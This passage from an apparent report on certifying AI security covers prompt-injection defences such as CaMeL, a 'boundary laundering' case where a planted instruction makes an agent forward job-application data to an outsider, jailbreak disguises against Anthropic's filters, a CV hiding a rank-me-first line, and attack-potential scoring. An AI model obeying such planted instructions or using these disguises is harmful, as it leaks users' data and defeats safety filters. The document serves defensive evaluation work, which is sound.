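| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that a good enough model needs no mediator, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak and a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested. The 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 949 also extends to 0.4%, so the true rate may not be zero. CaMeL's zeros are better evidence than GPT-5.5's because they have a structural reason that an evaluator could check.

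The few attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents matter for certification. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applications to be sent to a colleague. One agent fetches the applications, which contain a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treats the text as untrusted data, but then pastes the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats any request as coming from its trusted user, so it follows the planted instruction and also sends the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also argue that, if agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another agent, any system with more than one agent and an untrusted source of data has some user request for which this happens.

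A vendor who certified each of these agents separately would presumably assume that the user's request is trustworthy. Each certificate could be correct, but connecting the agents would make that assumption false. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

If the only requirement is that untrusted data can't add actions to the plan, both of CaMeL's models can stay outside the security functionality. The interpreter has to enforce that requirement, and it is much larger than four refund rules. It also has a known gap. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the ticket mentions damage. If the ticket doesn't mention damage, the change never runs, and the interpreter may label the "no" as trusted even though it depends on the ticket. An evaluator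 would have to treat this gap as a potential vulnerability in the component that everything else relies on.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without security policies, so the figures measure only how well the design protects the plan, not how well it handles bad data within a valid plan. For the accountant with the altered invoice, CaMeL could have the quarantined model extract the bank details and leave the comparison to ordinary code. A line in the invoice telling the model to answer yes would then have no effect, but one telling it to report the supplier's real account number might still work, and a fraudster impersonating a supplier could well know that number.

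### How much usefulness survives

Rules strict enough to be safe may remove the reason for using a model. The shop could stop nearly all false refunds by paying only after its warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, because the model can't fake the scan. But then a web form could issue the refunds, and customers whose parcels never arrived would get nothing. Anderson's panel accepted a similar restriction in 1972. It thought existing machines could support a reasonably secure query system if users could only submit queries.

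On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points. Somebody also has to document the format of every tool's output in advance. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to its plan before seeing any data. An unprotected agent that finds something unexpected in a file can decide to open another file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan already provided for it. Attackers exploit that same freedom to change course, so no better implementation will restore all of it.

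Better models may write better plans. The results for the two strongest models tested are encouraging, since CaMeL lowered the score by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one point more. But a better plan often has more branches, and untrusted data can still influence which branch the program takes, so a planner that provides for every situation also gives an attacker more branches to exploit.

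The more convincing reply is that the rules only have to keep losses from wrong actions tolerable, not identify the right action. Shops already let new employees issue small refunds without proof that they are honest, and send larger ones to a manager. A shop that can bear losing 2,000 dollars a day can set the quota at that amount and let the model use its judgement below it.

A quota works when harm comes in units that the mediator can count, such as dollars, messages or deleted files, and when no single unit is a disaster. It doesn't work when the harm comes from what the text says. If a customer asks whether she can safely keep using a recalled heater and the model answers yes, a quota on replies won't help her. The mediator could restrict the model to a list of approved answers, which may be the right choice for questions like hers, but the shop would then be paying for a language model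 only to select from that list.

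## A learned safety filter as a security function, and the precedent of biometrics

The usual alternative to a list of approved answers is a second model that checks the first model's inputs and outputs. With such a filter, an operator can let people ask a chatbot whatever they like. But the filter then enforces a security requirement, so the laboratory has to evaluate it even though its behaviour came from training.

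### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds filters to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main concern is the universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to a long series of questions, and could use a universal jailbreak to get them all.

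*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the early filters. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generated example requests and replies of each kind. Software then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and the researchers trained the filter on the results.

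The successor described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, works in two stages. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum, reads the numbers that the guarded model computes as it writes and turns them into a score. If the score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also reads the conversation, and the system combines the two:

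final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

| | Prototype, 2025 | Cheaper version, 2025 | Version of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | People attacked it for an estimated 4,720 hours | 5,681 automated attacks of kinds left out of training | People attacked it for 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked, against 14% without the filter | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
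| Refusals of real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | – | 23.7% of the model's own | 3.5% of what the last generation of filters needed |

In the 2026 test, a high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

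The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but they measured a rate of only 0.073% for a last-generation system, and two intermediate designs refused less than 0.04%. The robustness figures depend on very few vulnerabilities. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on one of the intermediate designs and one in 198,000 attempts on the latest. If the latest design were no better than that intermediate one, and vulnerabilities turned up at a constant rate, testers would still have found one or none about 48% of the time.

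### What a functional requirement could say

Suppose the vendor of the inference server adds such a filter and wants the certificate to cover it. The vendor might claim that the filter blocks every reply that would help somebody make a chemical weapon. An evaluator couldn't test this claim, because chemists would disagree about how much a general explanation helps. Referring to the constitution would reduce the disagreement but not end it, since somebody would still have to decide which category a reply belongs to.

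Some of the filter's work does have exact right answers. The vendor can require that every request and reply passes through the filter, and that the user receives nothing more once the score crosses the threshold. These requirements are worth testing because the ordinary code around the filter can fail even when the filter judges correctly. During the 2025 trial, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had correctly flagged a reply.

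To make the filter's judgement testable, the vendor could claim that this version blocks at least 95% of the attacks in one file and refuses at most 0.1% of the harmless requests in another. A laboratory can check that claim by running both files and counting the results. However, the buyer wants to know how the filter will handle requests that nobody has sent yet.

The probe in the 2026 design reads the guarded model's internal calculations, so the model contributes to the decision and becomes part of the security functionality. A vendor can therefore no longer use Nielson's strategy of leaving the model out, and needs a new probe whenever it replaces the model. A filter that reads only text avoids these problems, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone.

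### Three divided by the number of trials

A vendor can make a claim about unseen requests by testing a random sample. Suppose the filter misses a share p of harmful requests, and an evaluator sends it n of them, chosen independently from the kind it will meet in use. The chance that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

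(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a miss, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the filter misses at most 0.1%.

For a service with ten million requests a day, the meaning of this result depends on which requests the evaluator sampled. If the 3,000 trials were a random sample of all requests, the clean result is compatible with as many as 10,000 harmful replies a day. If the trials were all harmful requests, and the service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, the result is compatible with one harmful reply a day. A functional requirement that gives a rate is therefore nearly useless unless it specifies which requests the rate applies to.

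The evaluator would need 30 million clean trials to reduce the 10,000 to one. Somebody has to judge each reply, because there is no answer key. One person judging a reply a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take 250 years. An automated grader would be faster, but it would probably be another learned component. Sharma and colleagues used one, and the most successful participants mainly exploited the grader rather than the filter, for instance by getting the model to write very long replies that collected points through sheer volume.

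### When an attacker chooses the requests

The bound assumes that the requests in the test resemble those in use. An attacker looks for requests that don't.

If one unusual phrasing in a million gets past the filter, an evaluator who sends 3,000 random requests has a 0.3% chance of hitting it. An attacker who finds it can use it for every question and then post it online. When other people copy the phrasing, the miss rate for their requests is close to 100%, even though the filter has not changed since it passed the test.

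This is roughly what happened to the last generation of Anthropic's filters, which examined requests and replies separately. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that a filter examining only the reply would not detect the harmful content. Such disguises also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference between the two matters more than the average, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

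Tests published in 2025 and 2026 show that defences which stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against people who can study the defences and adapt. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts against one of the intermediate designs without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

For the same reason, one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not the probability that the next attack will work. The attempts weren't independent, since people spend hours refining a single idea, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. The hours are more useful, because a statement that paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours would suit the part of an evaluation that deals with attack potential. That result applies only to those testers, and a more skilled group might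 find a universal jailbreak in a week.

### Faces and fingerprints

Laboratories evaluate phones that unlock when they recognise their owner, even though the recognition is sometimes wrong. Certification therefore doesn't require a right answer for every input, and these phones are the strongest counterexample to the view that learned components can't be certified.

The requirements are in BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022). BIO-iTC is an international community of companies, government agencies and laboratories, and a PP-Module is a set of requirements that extends a Protection Profile, in this case one for mobile devices. The module describes a matcher by its function, which is to extract features from a face, finger, eye or vein pattern, compare them with a stored template and decide whether they are similar enough. The requirements therefore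 apply equally to rules written by an engineer and to a neural network trained on faces, which phones now commonly use.

The threat is a casual one, in which somebody picks up the phone and tries his own face or finger. Since the standard catalogue has no component for this, BIO-iTC defined one, with blanks for two error rates:

- The phone may accept a stranger at most 0.01% of the time, which is also the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN at the first try.
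- It may reject its owner at most 5% of the time.

Both limits apply to the upper end of a confidence interval of at least 80%, so a vendor can't satisfy them with a lucky result from a small test. The rest of the requirement is ordinary Common Criteria language. The standard doesn't require anyone to predict which stranger's face will open the phone, which nobody could do.

BIO-iTC also points vendors to the "rule of 3", the bound derived above. To claim a false match rate of 0.01% with 95% confidence, a vendor needs 30,000 comparisons between different people without a false match. At 80% confidence, about 16,000 are enough. Comparing each of 246 people with every other gives 30,135 pairs, so the vendor doesn't have to recruit 30,000 people. The bound is only approximate in that case because the pairs aren't fully independent. A person whose face resembles many others, for example, appears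 in 245 of them.

The laboratory doesn't repeat this test, so the error rates, which make this precedent interesting for AI, come from the developer. In its guide for evaluators, BIO-iTC tells them to rely solely on the developer's performance report, after checking that the developer followed an accepted test protocol. It gives two reasons: the certificate covers only unlocking the device, not payments or banking, and the device limits consecutive failed attempts. Evaluators do test some things themselves, such as whether the device rejects a poor sample from a finger held at the wrong angle.

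### Fakes from a catalogue

A thief who uses a silicone copy of the owner's fingerprint is deliberately trying to fool the sensor, which the industry calls a presentation attack. The general standard for evaluating biometric products, ISO/IEC's *Information security criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, provides functional components and extra duties for evaluators, and ISO/IEC (2020) devotes a separate part to detecting fakes. DERMALOG (2020) wrote a Security Target for a kit that only detects fake fingerprints, and the Security Target conforms to a Protection Profile for such products.

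For phones, the 2022 module made presentation attack detection (PAD) optional. The January 2026 draft, BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), requires the vendor to choose a level of protection but still allows "no PAD". It adds a threat in which the attacker follows published instructions for making a fake. The phone may accept at most 15% of attempts with any one type of fake at level 1, and at most 7% at level 2 or higher.

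Evaluators take the fakes for both functional and penetration testing from a catalogue. According to BIO-iTC's *BIO PAD Toolbox Overview*, the catalogue contains the common kinds for each part of the body, drawn from published research and members' experience. Evaluators test only with artificial objects, so a dead person's eye is out of scope.

The 7% limit is 700 times the limit for casual attackers. If a phone allowed five independent tries, a thief whose fake worked 7% of the time would get in about 30% of the time. Even in this mature field, the promised protection is much weaker against deliberate attacks, and it covers only the kinds of fake in the catalogue.

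### How far the precedent carries

A vendor could copy this structure for a text filter. The figures below are illustrative.

| Claim about the filter | Counterpart on a phone | Smallest clean test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It misses at most 0.1% of plainly worded requests for restricted content | A stranger tries his own face | 3,000 requests |
| It misses at most 7% of each type of attack in a dated catalogue | A thief uses a known kind of fake | About 43 attacks of each type |
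| It refuses at most 0.1% of ordinary requests | The phone rejects its owner | 3,000 requests |

The claim about ordinary requests is the soundest, because honest users aren't trying to get refused and real traffic is plentiful. The vendor would need more than the minimum sample, since a filter that refuses 0.05% of requests will usually refuse at least one of 3,000, but the extra requests are easy to collect.

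The claim about plain requests is weaker because somebody has to decide which requests are harmful, whereas a vendor testing face recognition knows who sat in front of the camera. The filter's vendor could use only examples on which several experts agree. The rate would then apply only to clear cases, and the filter is most likely to be wrong on borderline ones.

For catalogued attacks, the biometric rule is stricter than the figures Anthropic published, because BIO-iTC applies its 7% limit to each type of fake separately. If a catalogue had 100 equally common types of attack, and a filter always stopped 95 of them and never stopped the other five, it would block 95% of attacks overall but still fail. It should fail, because an attacker would use one of the five.

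The biometric scheme helps little with attacks outside its catalogue, and this is where phone sensors and text filters differ most. A phone only checks whether the finger belongs to the enrolled person. An attacker needs the phone and a copy of its owner's finger, and he can try only what can be presented to a sensor. After a few failures the phone stops accepting fingers, and a successful attack opens only that phone. Someone attacking a text filter can write anything, in any language or in a newly invented code, and can open another account when the operator closes the first. A prompt that works can also be copied with no effort, so a success rate that is tolerable for silicone fingers could be far too high for a text filter.

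Biometric catalogues also go out of date. The revision history of FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of an industry group's separate certification programme, records the addition of deepfake videos to the tests. But a new jailbreak requires only a new idea, without the new materials or equipment that a new kind of fake usually needs. A Common Criteria certificate normally stays on the list for five years, and Anthropic published the attacks that used scattered questions and code words a year after its first report on the filters those attacks defeated.

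## Two ISO projects to extend the Common Criteria to AI

BIO-iTC wrote its rules for one kind of learned component, so a vendor certifying a text filter would have to adapt them without official guidance. The working group in charge of the Common Criteria has started two projects that may eventually provide some guidance. ISO/IEC 26160 is meant to explain how evaluators should apply the existing requirements to AI. ISO/IEC 25959 is meant to score attacks on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind image recognition and language models.

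Both projects are at an early stage. ISO/IEC still listed 26160 as a proposal on 16 November 2025 and registered it as a project on 3 February 2026. Work on 25959 began on 18 September 2025, according to ISO/IEC. An ISO entry for a standard with the same subject and committee, presumably 25959, shows that comments on a draft are circulating.

| | ISO/IEC 26160 | ISO/IEC 25959 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Evaluating AI functions | Attack potential for deep learning |
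| Project began | 3 February 2026 | 18 September 2025 |
| Stage | 20.00, project registered | 20.60, comments circulating |
| Editors | Countries not published | Eight, from China, Korea, Japan and the United States |
| Public draft text | None found | None found |

Stage 20 is the preparatory stage. A committee draft, a draft international standard and final approval come after it, so no laboratory can use either document yet.

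### Application notes and a possible new class

ISO/IEC describes 26160 as a set of AI-specific application notes. Some will explain assurance requirements from Part 3 of the Common Criteria, and others will explain work units, the individual steps of the evaluation method. The document also "considers" a new class of functional requirements for AI, so this class is less certain to appear than the notes.

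Evaluators may need the notes more than a new class, because a learned component fits the existing text badly in several places. One is the "implementation representation", which evaluators examine from EAL4 upwards. Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) repeats the standard's definition of this as the least abstract representation of the security functions, the one the developer uses to create them. For a firewall, this is the source code. For a neural network, it could be the weights, which engineers can't read the way they read code. It could also be the training program and the data, which people can read but which don't show what the network learned. A note would have to specify one of these or require both.

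The developer must also explain any functional differences between the product and a copy regenerated from its development files. If a vendor trains a filter twice on the same data, the two versions will usually have different weights and may make mistakes on different requests. Evaluators would need to know which of these differences matter.

The search for known flaws also needs attention, because at the two lowest levels of vulnerability analysis, ISO/IEC expects evaluators to know what they could learn from security mailing lists and bulletins, but not from particular conference papers or university theses. Researchers described the attacks on shared caches in such papers, so an evaluator at these levels could follow the method properly and never learn of the attacks.

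Under the existing text, evaluators compare actual test results with expected ones, but the developer may process the raw results first if the test documents explain how. The vendor of a text filter could therefore reduce thousands of replies to one error rate and compare it with the rate in the Security Target.

If 26160 includes a new class, its requirements should meet the conditions that evaluators already apply to requirements from outside the standard catalogue. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board says each requirement must be measurable and objective, so that somebody can demonstrate whether a product conforms, and must be one that existing components can't express clearly. A requirement that instructions in an invoice don't affect the reply meets the second condition but not the first. A requirement with blanks for an error rate, a confidence level and a named set of requests could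 meet both. Putting such a requirement in a common class would save vendors from writing their own versions and let buyers compare results, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster's instructions in an invoice from affecting the reply an accountant receives.

### How evaluators score an attack

The other project deals with attack potential. When evaluators find an attack that works, they estimate the effort it took by adding up points for five factors. The points below come from the final ISO/IEC draft of the 2022 edition of the evaluation method.

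| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several different fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) 3, sensitive (limited to certain teams) 7, critical (known to a few people) 11 |
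| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack isn't possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

The window of opportunity depends on how much access the attack needs. It is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and "difficult" if it needs more. An attacker can buy or build specialised equipment without undue effort, whereas bespoke equipment is very expensive, restricted or made for the purpose.

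The total shows which of the five levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5) the product can still claim:

| Total | Attack potential | Levels the product can still claim | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | None |

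A product fails the vulnerability assessment if a single working attack scores too low for the level its vendor claims. For example, a product claimed at level 5 fails if the evaluators break it with an attack that scores 21 points.

ISO/IEC illustrates the method with a terminal that anyone can walk up to. Users choose a number of four to six digits, without repeated digits or runs such as 7654. The worst case is four digits, which leaves 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the runs. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can safely make five guesses every five minutes. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which take about 42 hours. The attack scores one point for time and zero for the other factors.

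The terminal's total of 1 fails at every level. The example's explanation describes the score as below Basic and therefore unrated, although the table starts Basic at zero, but this slip doesn't change the result. If everybody had to use a longer number with six different digits, the average attack would take about 52 days and score 7, and the terminal would still fail at every level.

ISO/IEC published a new edition of the method in May 2026. Its annex on vulnerability assessment is normative (binding). The listed main changes include revised terminology and work units, but no change to the points.

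### A table for deep learning

ISO/IEC acknowledges that the values aren't mathematically proven and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a type of technology. This allows for 25959, whose subject ISO describes as an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, in uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. Other fields may use the table "where desired".

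ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) is the abstract of a talk by one of the project's editors, dated 1 October 2026 in Rome. The talk's planned focus extends beyond images to imminent threats to deep learning, including language models, and to agents. The editors are developing attack scenarios for three kinds of threat: adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model; data poisoning, which corrupts what the model learns from; and model inversion, which recovers information about the training data. They want to measure the attack potential that each scenario requires and then match the level of assurance to the scenarios that a product must withstand.

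The project grew out of a proposal for a new evaluation framework, which the editor presented at the same annual conference in Doha in 2024 and Songdo in 2025. Eight national standards bodies supported it. The Songdo programme, ICCC (2025), lists a talk on rethinking assurance by Naruki Kai of Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency in a session on AI, but doesn't connect any talk with the project.

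It is unclear whether scenarios for language models will appear in this standard or in a later one. A laboratory could borrow a table made for images, but it would have to review some of the values, because an attacker who alters a road sign to fool a car's camera has to print the sign and put it up along the road, while one who jailbreaks a language model only has to type. The editors' plans include possible new projects to try the scores on a model target of evaluation, which suggests that nobody has yet validated them on a product.

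### A jailbreak and a theft of weights

The author found no published score for a jailbreak or a theft of weights, and made the estimates below using the general table. They cover two jailbreaks through a public chat page and two thefts from the confidential server described earlier, whose memory an attacker can tap with cheap equipment.

| Factor | Jailbreak copied from a website | New jailbreak found by an expert | Break-in by an outside team | Theft by the hosting company's technician |
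|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 7 | 26 | 9 |
| Levels failed | All | All | None | All |

Anyone can paste a jailbreak from a website into a chat page. The expert in the second column needs a few days, about as long as the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's latest test. Both attacks score in the lowest band, so a vendor who claimed that its filter resists them would fail evaluation at every level.

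A public interface makes the claim hard to sustain because three of the five factors add no points. The attacker has unlimited access, uses an ordinary computer and needs only public information. To reach the ten points required for levels 1 and 2, a filter would have to resist an expert for more than two weeks, a proficient attacker for more than a month, or a layman for more than two months. An operator who closes suspicious accounts could argue for a higher score. If an expert needed several weeks and dozens of accounts, an evaluator might count the window of opportunity as moderate, but this would help only until somebody published the successful prompt.

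The method also does not specify how to count the time of people who work in parallel. ISO/IEC defines elapsed time as the total time "taken by an attacker", and an attacker may be several people. Anthropic's testers, for example, spent 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The same number of hours would take one person 217 eight-hour days, which scores 19, but would take forty people working in parallel just over a working week, which scores 2.

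The outside team gets 26 points on the assumption that it prepares for up to three months, needs experts in hardware and cryptography, and obtains some confidential information about the server. Small differences in an evaluator's estimate can change the verdict. If the team prepared for only two months, the total would be 23 and the server would fail at level 5.

The technician does far better because he can follow a published attack and already works in the building. He needs a few days to assemble the equipment and 15 minutes at the machine. He counts as proficient in the table, but if the evaluators decided that the work needed an expert, he would score 12 and the server would pass levels 1 and 2.

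The window of opportunity measures the access an attack needs, not how hard it is to get past the guards, so both thefts get one point. The only other choice is "none", which excludes the attack from the calculation. ISO/IEC gives the example of a site with regular patrols, where an intruder can't stay undetected for the two weeks the attack requires. Patrols justify "none" much less well for an attack that takes 15 minutes, and not at all for one by a technician who has a reason to be there. Evaluators would probably never score the technician's attack, because the Security Target assumes that people with physical access are trustworthy.

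### Copied attacks and cheaper expertise

The first two columns of the table can describe the same jailbreak before and after somebody publishes it. Finding it scores seven points for an expert, and using it after publication scores zero for everyone else. ISO/IEC recognises this effect in general terms. It notes in its method that people may create attack tools that require little expertise and distribute them freely, and it expects the analysis of a weakness to produce step-by-step instructions for attacking another copy of the product. But the table adds the difficulty of finding an attack and the difficulty of using it into one number. A table for deep learning could score them separately, so that a buyer could see how much protection would remain after publication.

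Stolen weights can also be copied, so someone has to steal them only once. The 26 points describe the effort of that first theft, and anyone who later receives the file gets the model without attacking anything.

Attack potential also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. At Songdo, two speakers from Italy's national cybersecurity agency compared it with scores from ordinary vulnerability management. Their ICCC talk, *An (Updated) Journey Through Attack Potential, CVSS Score And EPSS Score*, describes a pilot project to examine whether CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, could help evaluators. It also explores using EPSS, which predicts how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, to help decide which remaining risks to accept. A similar measure might suit jailbreaks, since people are very likely to use a published jailbreak that takes a minute to copy.

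AI tools create another difficulty by reducing the effort needed for attacks of every kind, including those on ordinary software. If breaking into a gateway takes an expert two months with standard equipment and public information, the attack scores 7 + 6 = 13, and the gateway passes levels 1 and 2. If an AI tool lets a proficient attacker do the same work in a week a year later, the score drops to 1 + 3 = 4, and the unchanged gateway would fail at every level.

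An evaluator could try to count the tool as equipment. ISO/IEC classes the use of hundreds of computers linked over the internet as specialised equipment, so a large group of AI agents might add four points by analogy. The total would still be only 8. If anybody can subscribe to the tool, it probably counts as standard equipment and adds no points.

ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the abstract of a panel at the Rome conference, includes the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping and names both ISO projects as responses. It also lists risks for laboratories that use AI themselves, including leaks of confidential evidence, unreliable analysis and evaluators losing their skills. A search found no record of the panellists' answers. ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), the abstract of a talk, outlines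 an argument that roles, processes and activities will evolve and that nothing needs replacing. That may prove right for the procedure, but the points used to calculate attack potential need revising sooner, because a laboratory that relies on old estimates of time and expertise will overrate a product's resistance.

### Attackers with a state behind them

An attack can score up to 57 points, but even level 5 only requires a product to resist attacks that score up to 24. An attack that takes seven months and experts in two fields scores 19 + 8 = 27, so evaluators can pass a product even if they know the attack works. Criminals rarely put that much effort into an attack, but an intelligence service might.

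The American research organisation RAND built its scale for model weights around the attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest opponent that a developer can probably keep out:

| RAND level | Opponent |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take whatever opportunities they find |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
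| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

The two scales don't convert into each other. RAND rates the defences of a whole organisation, including its buildings and staff, while a Common Criteria evaluation rates a product in surroundings that the vendor describes. The scales also treat an attacker's motivation differently. ISO/IEC discusses motivation at length but gives it no points, because it is hard to turn into a probability or a sum of money, whereas RAND's two highest levels differ largely in how badly the attacking state wants the model weights.

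RAND's scale and the Common Criteria differ most clearly in how they treat insiders. RAND puts insiders in the middle of its scale and expects a developer to be able to stop them well before it has to consider foreign intelligence services, but a Security Target can exclude them with one assumption. A server could therefore pass the highest level of vulnerability analysis even if one dishonest technician in the building could steal the weights, a weakness that would keep the building below RAND's third level.

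## A Protection Profile for AI systems and European law

Neither ISO project will give laboratories a usable document soon. Two French groups have proposed their own ways to evaluate AI, which they presented in Rome on 1 October 2026. Vendors have a legal reason to be interested, because the European Union's AI Act lets some of them use a security certificate to show that they comply with part of the Act.

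### Two proposals from France

CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory, has developed a Protection Profile for AI systems. Ilyes Azouani, the laboratory's head of AI testing, presented it in a talk. The talk's abstract, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), describes the profile as modular and "agnostic", meaning that it applies to any kind of machine-learning model. A search in English found neither the profile nor any slides.

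According to the abstract, evaluators currently test an AI system by attacking its model. CLR Labs instead applies ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the assets that only AI systems have. It takes its definition of these assets from the draft European standard prEN 18282.

Suppose a vendor sells a system that ranks job applications, and somebody might corrupt its training data. An evaluator who attacks the model would measure how much damage corrupted data would do, by adding doctored applications, retraining the model and checking how far the ranking shifts. An evaluator who follows CLR Labs would presumably test how easily somebody could corrupt the data, by trying to break into the store that holds it. That evaluator might guess passwords, look for unpatched software or check whether an outside contractor can change records.

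Laboratories already know how to do penetration testing and can score a break-in with the existing attack potential table. But some attacks on AI systems don't involve breaking in. If the vendor collects training examples from public websites, an attacker can publish doctored examples there for the vendor to collect. A job applicant can add a line in white type to his CV telling the model to rank him first, then submit it through the normal application form.

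CLR Labs could cover this applicant's attack by listing the integrity of the ranking as an asset. But if an evaluator with no special skill took only an afternoon to find a line that worked, the attack would score zero and the product would fail at every level of vulnerability analysis. If the profile leaves the ranking out, products can pass without being evaluated against the attack. It is unclear from the abstract which choice CLR Labs made.

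The other proposal comes from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, and Serma Safety & Security, a French company. ICCC's programme gives only its title, "French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI", and its speakers, Julie Chuzel of ANSSI and Renaud Squelard of Serma. A search in English found no document describing the proposal. The title suggests, though only weakly, that the proposal is about products with some AI inside, such as Clavister's firewall, whose AI functions the vendor left out of the evaluation.

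In its risk analysis for the Paris AI summit, ANSSI describes AI systems as software systems that face the same threats as any other, including threats through the infrastructure that hosts them. That view is consistent with evaluating most of an AI product in the ordinary way, but it doesn't show how ANSSI would treat the learned part. ANSSI also certifies products, so French laboratories could probably start using an evaluation method once ANSSI accepted it.

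### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes its main security duty on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The illustrative inference server isn't a high-risk system in itself, but a recruitment system running on it would be.

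artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* sets out the general duty: high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under paragraph 5, which the law firm Lewis Silkin quotes, they must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The paragraph also names five problems that technical measures must address "where appropriate", listed by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya:

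- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which corrupts pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Under Article 42, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it holds a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, this presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate, or part of it, covers those requirements. Vendors can also show compliance without a certificate.

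The presumption also doesn't cover the rest of Article 15. In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, the legislators explain that certification doesn't affect the requirements on robustness and accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can also go wrong without an attacker, for instance when new data differ from its training data. If the recruitment system ranks people badly because CVs have changed since its training, a security certificate won't help the vendor.

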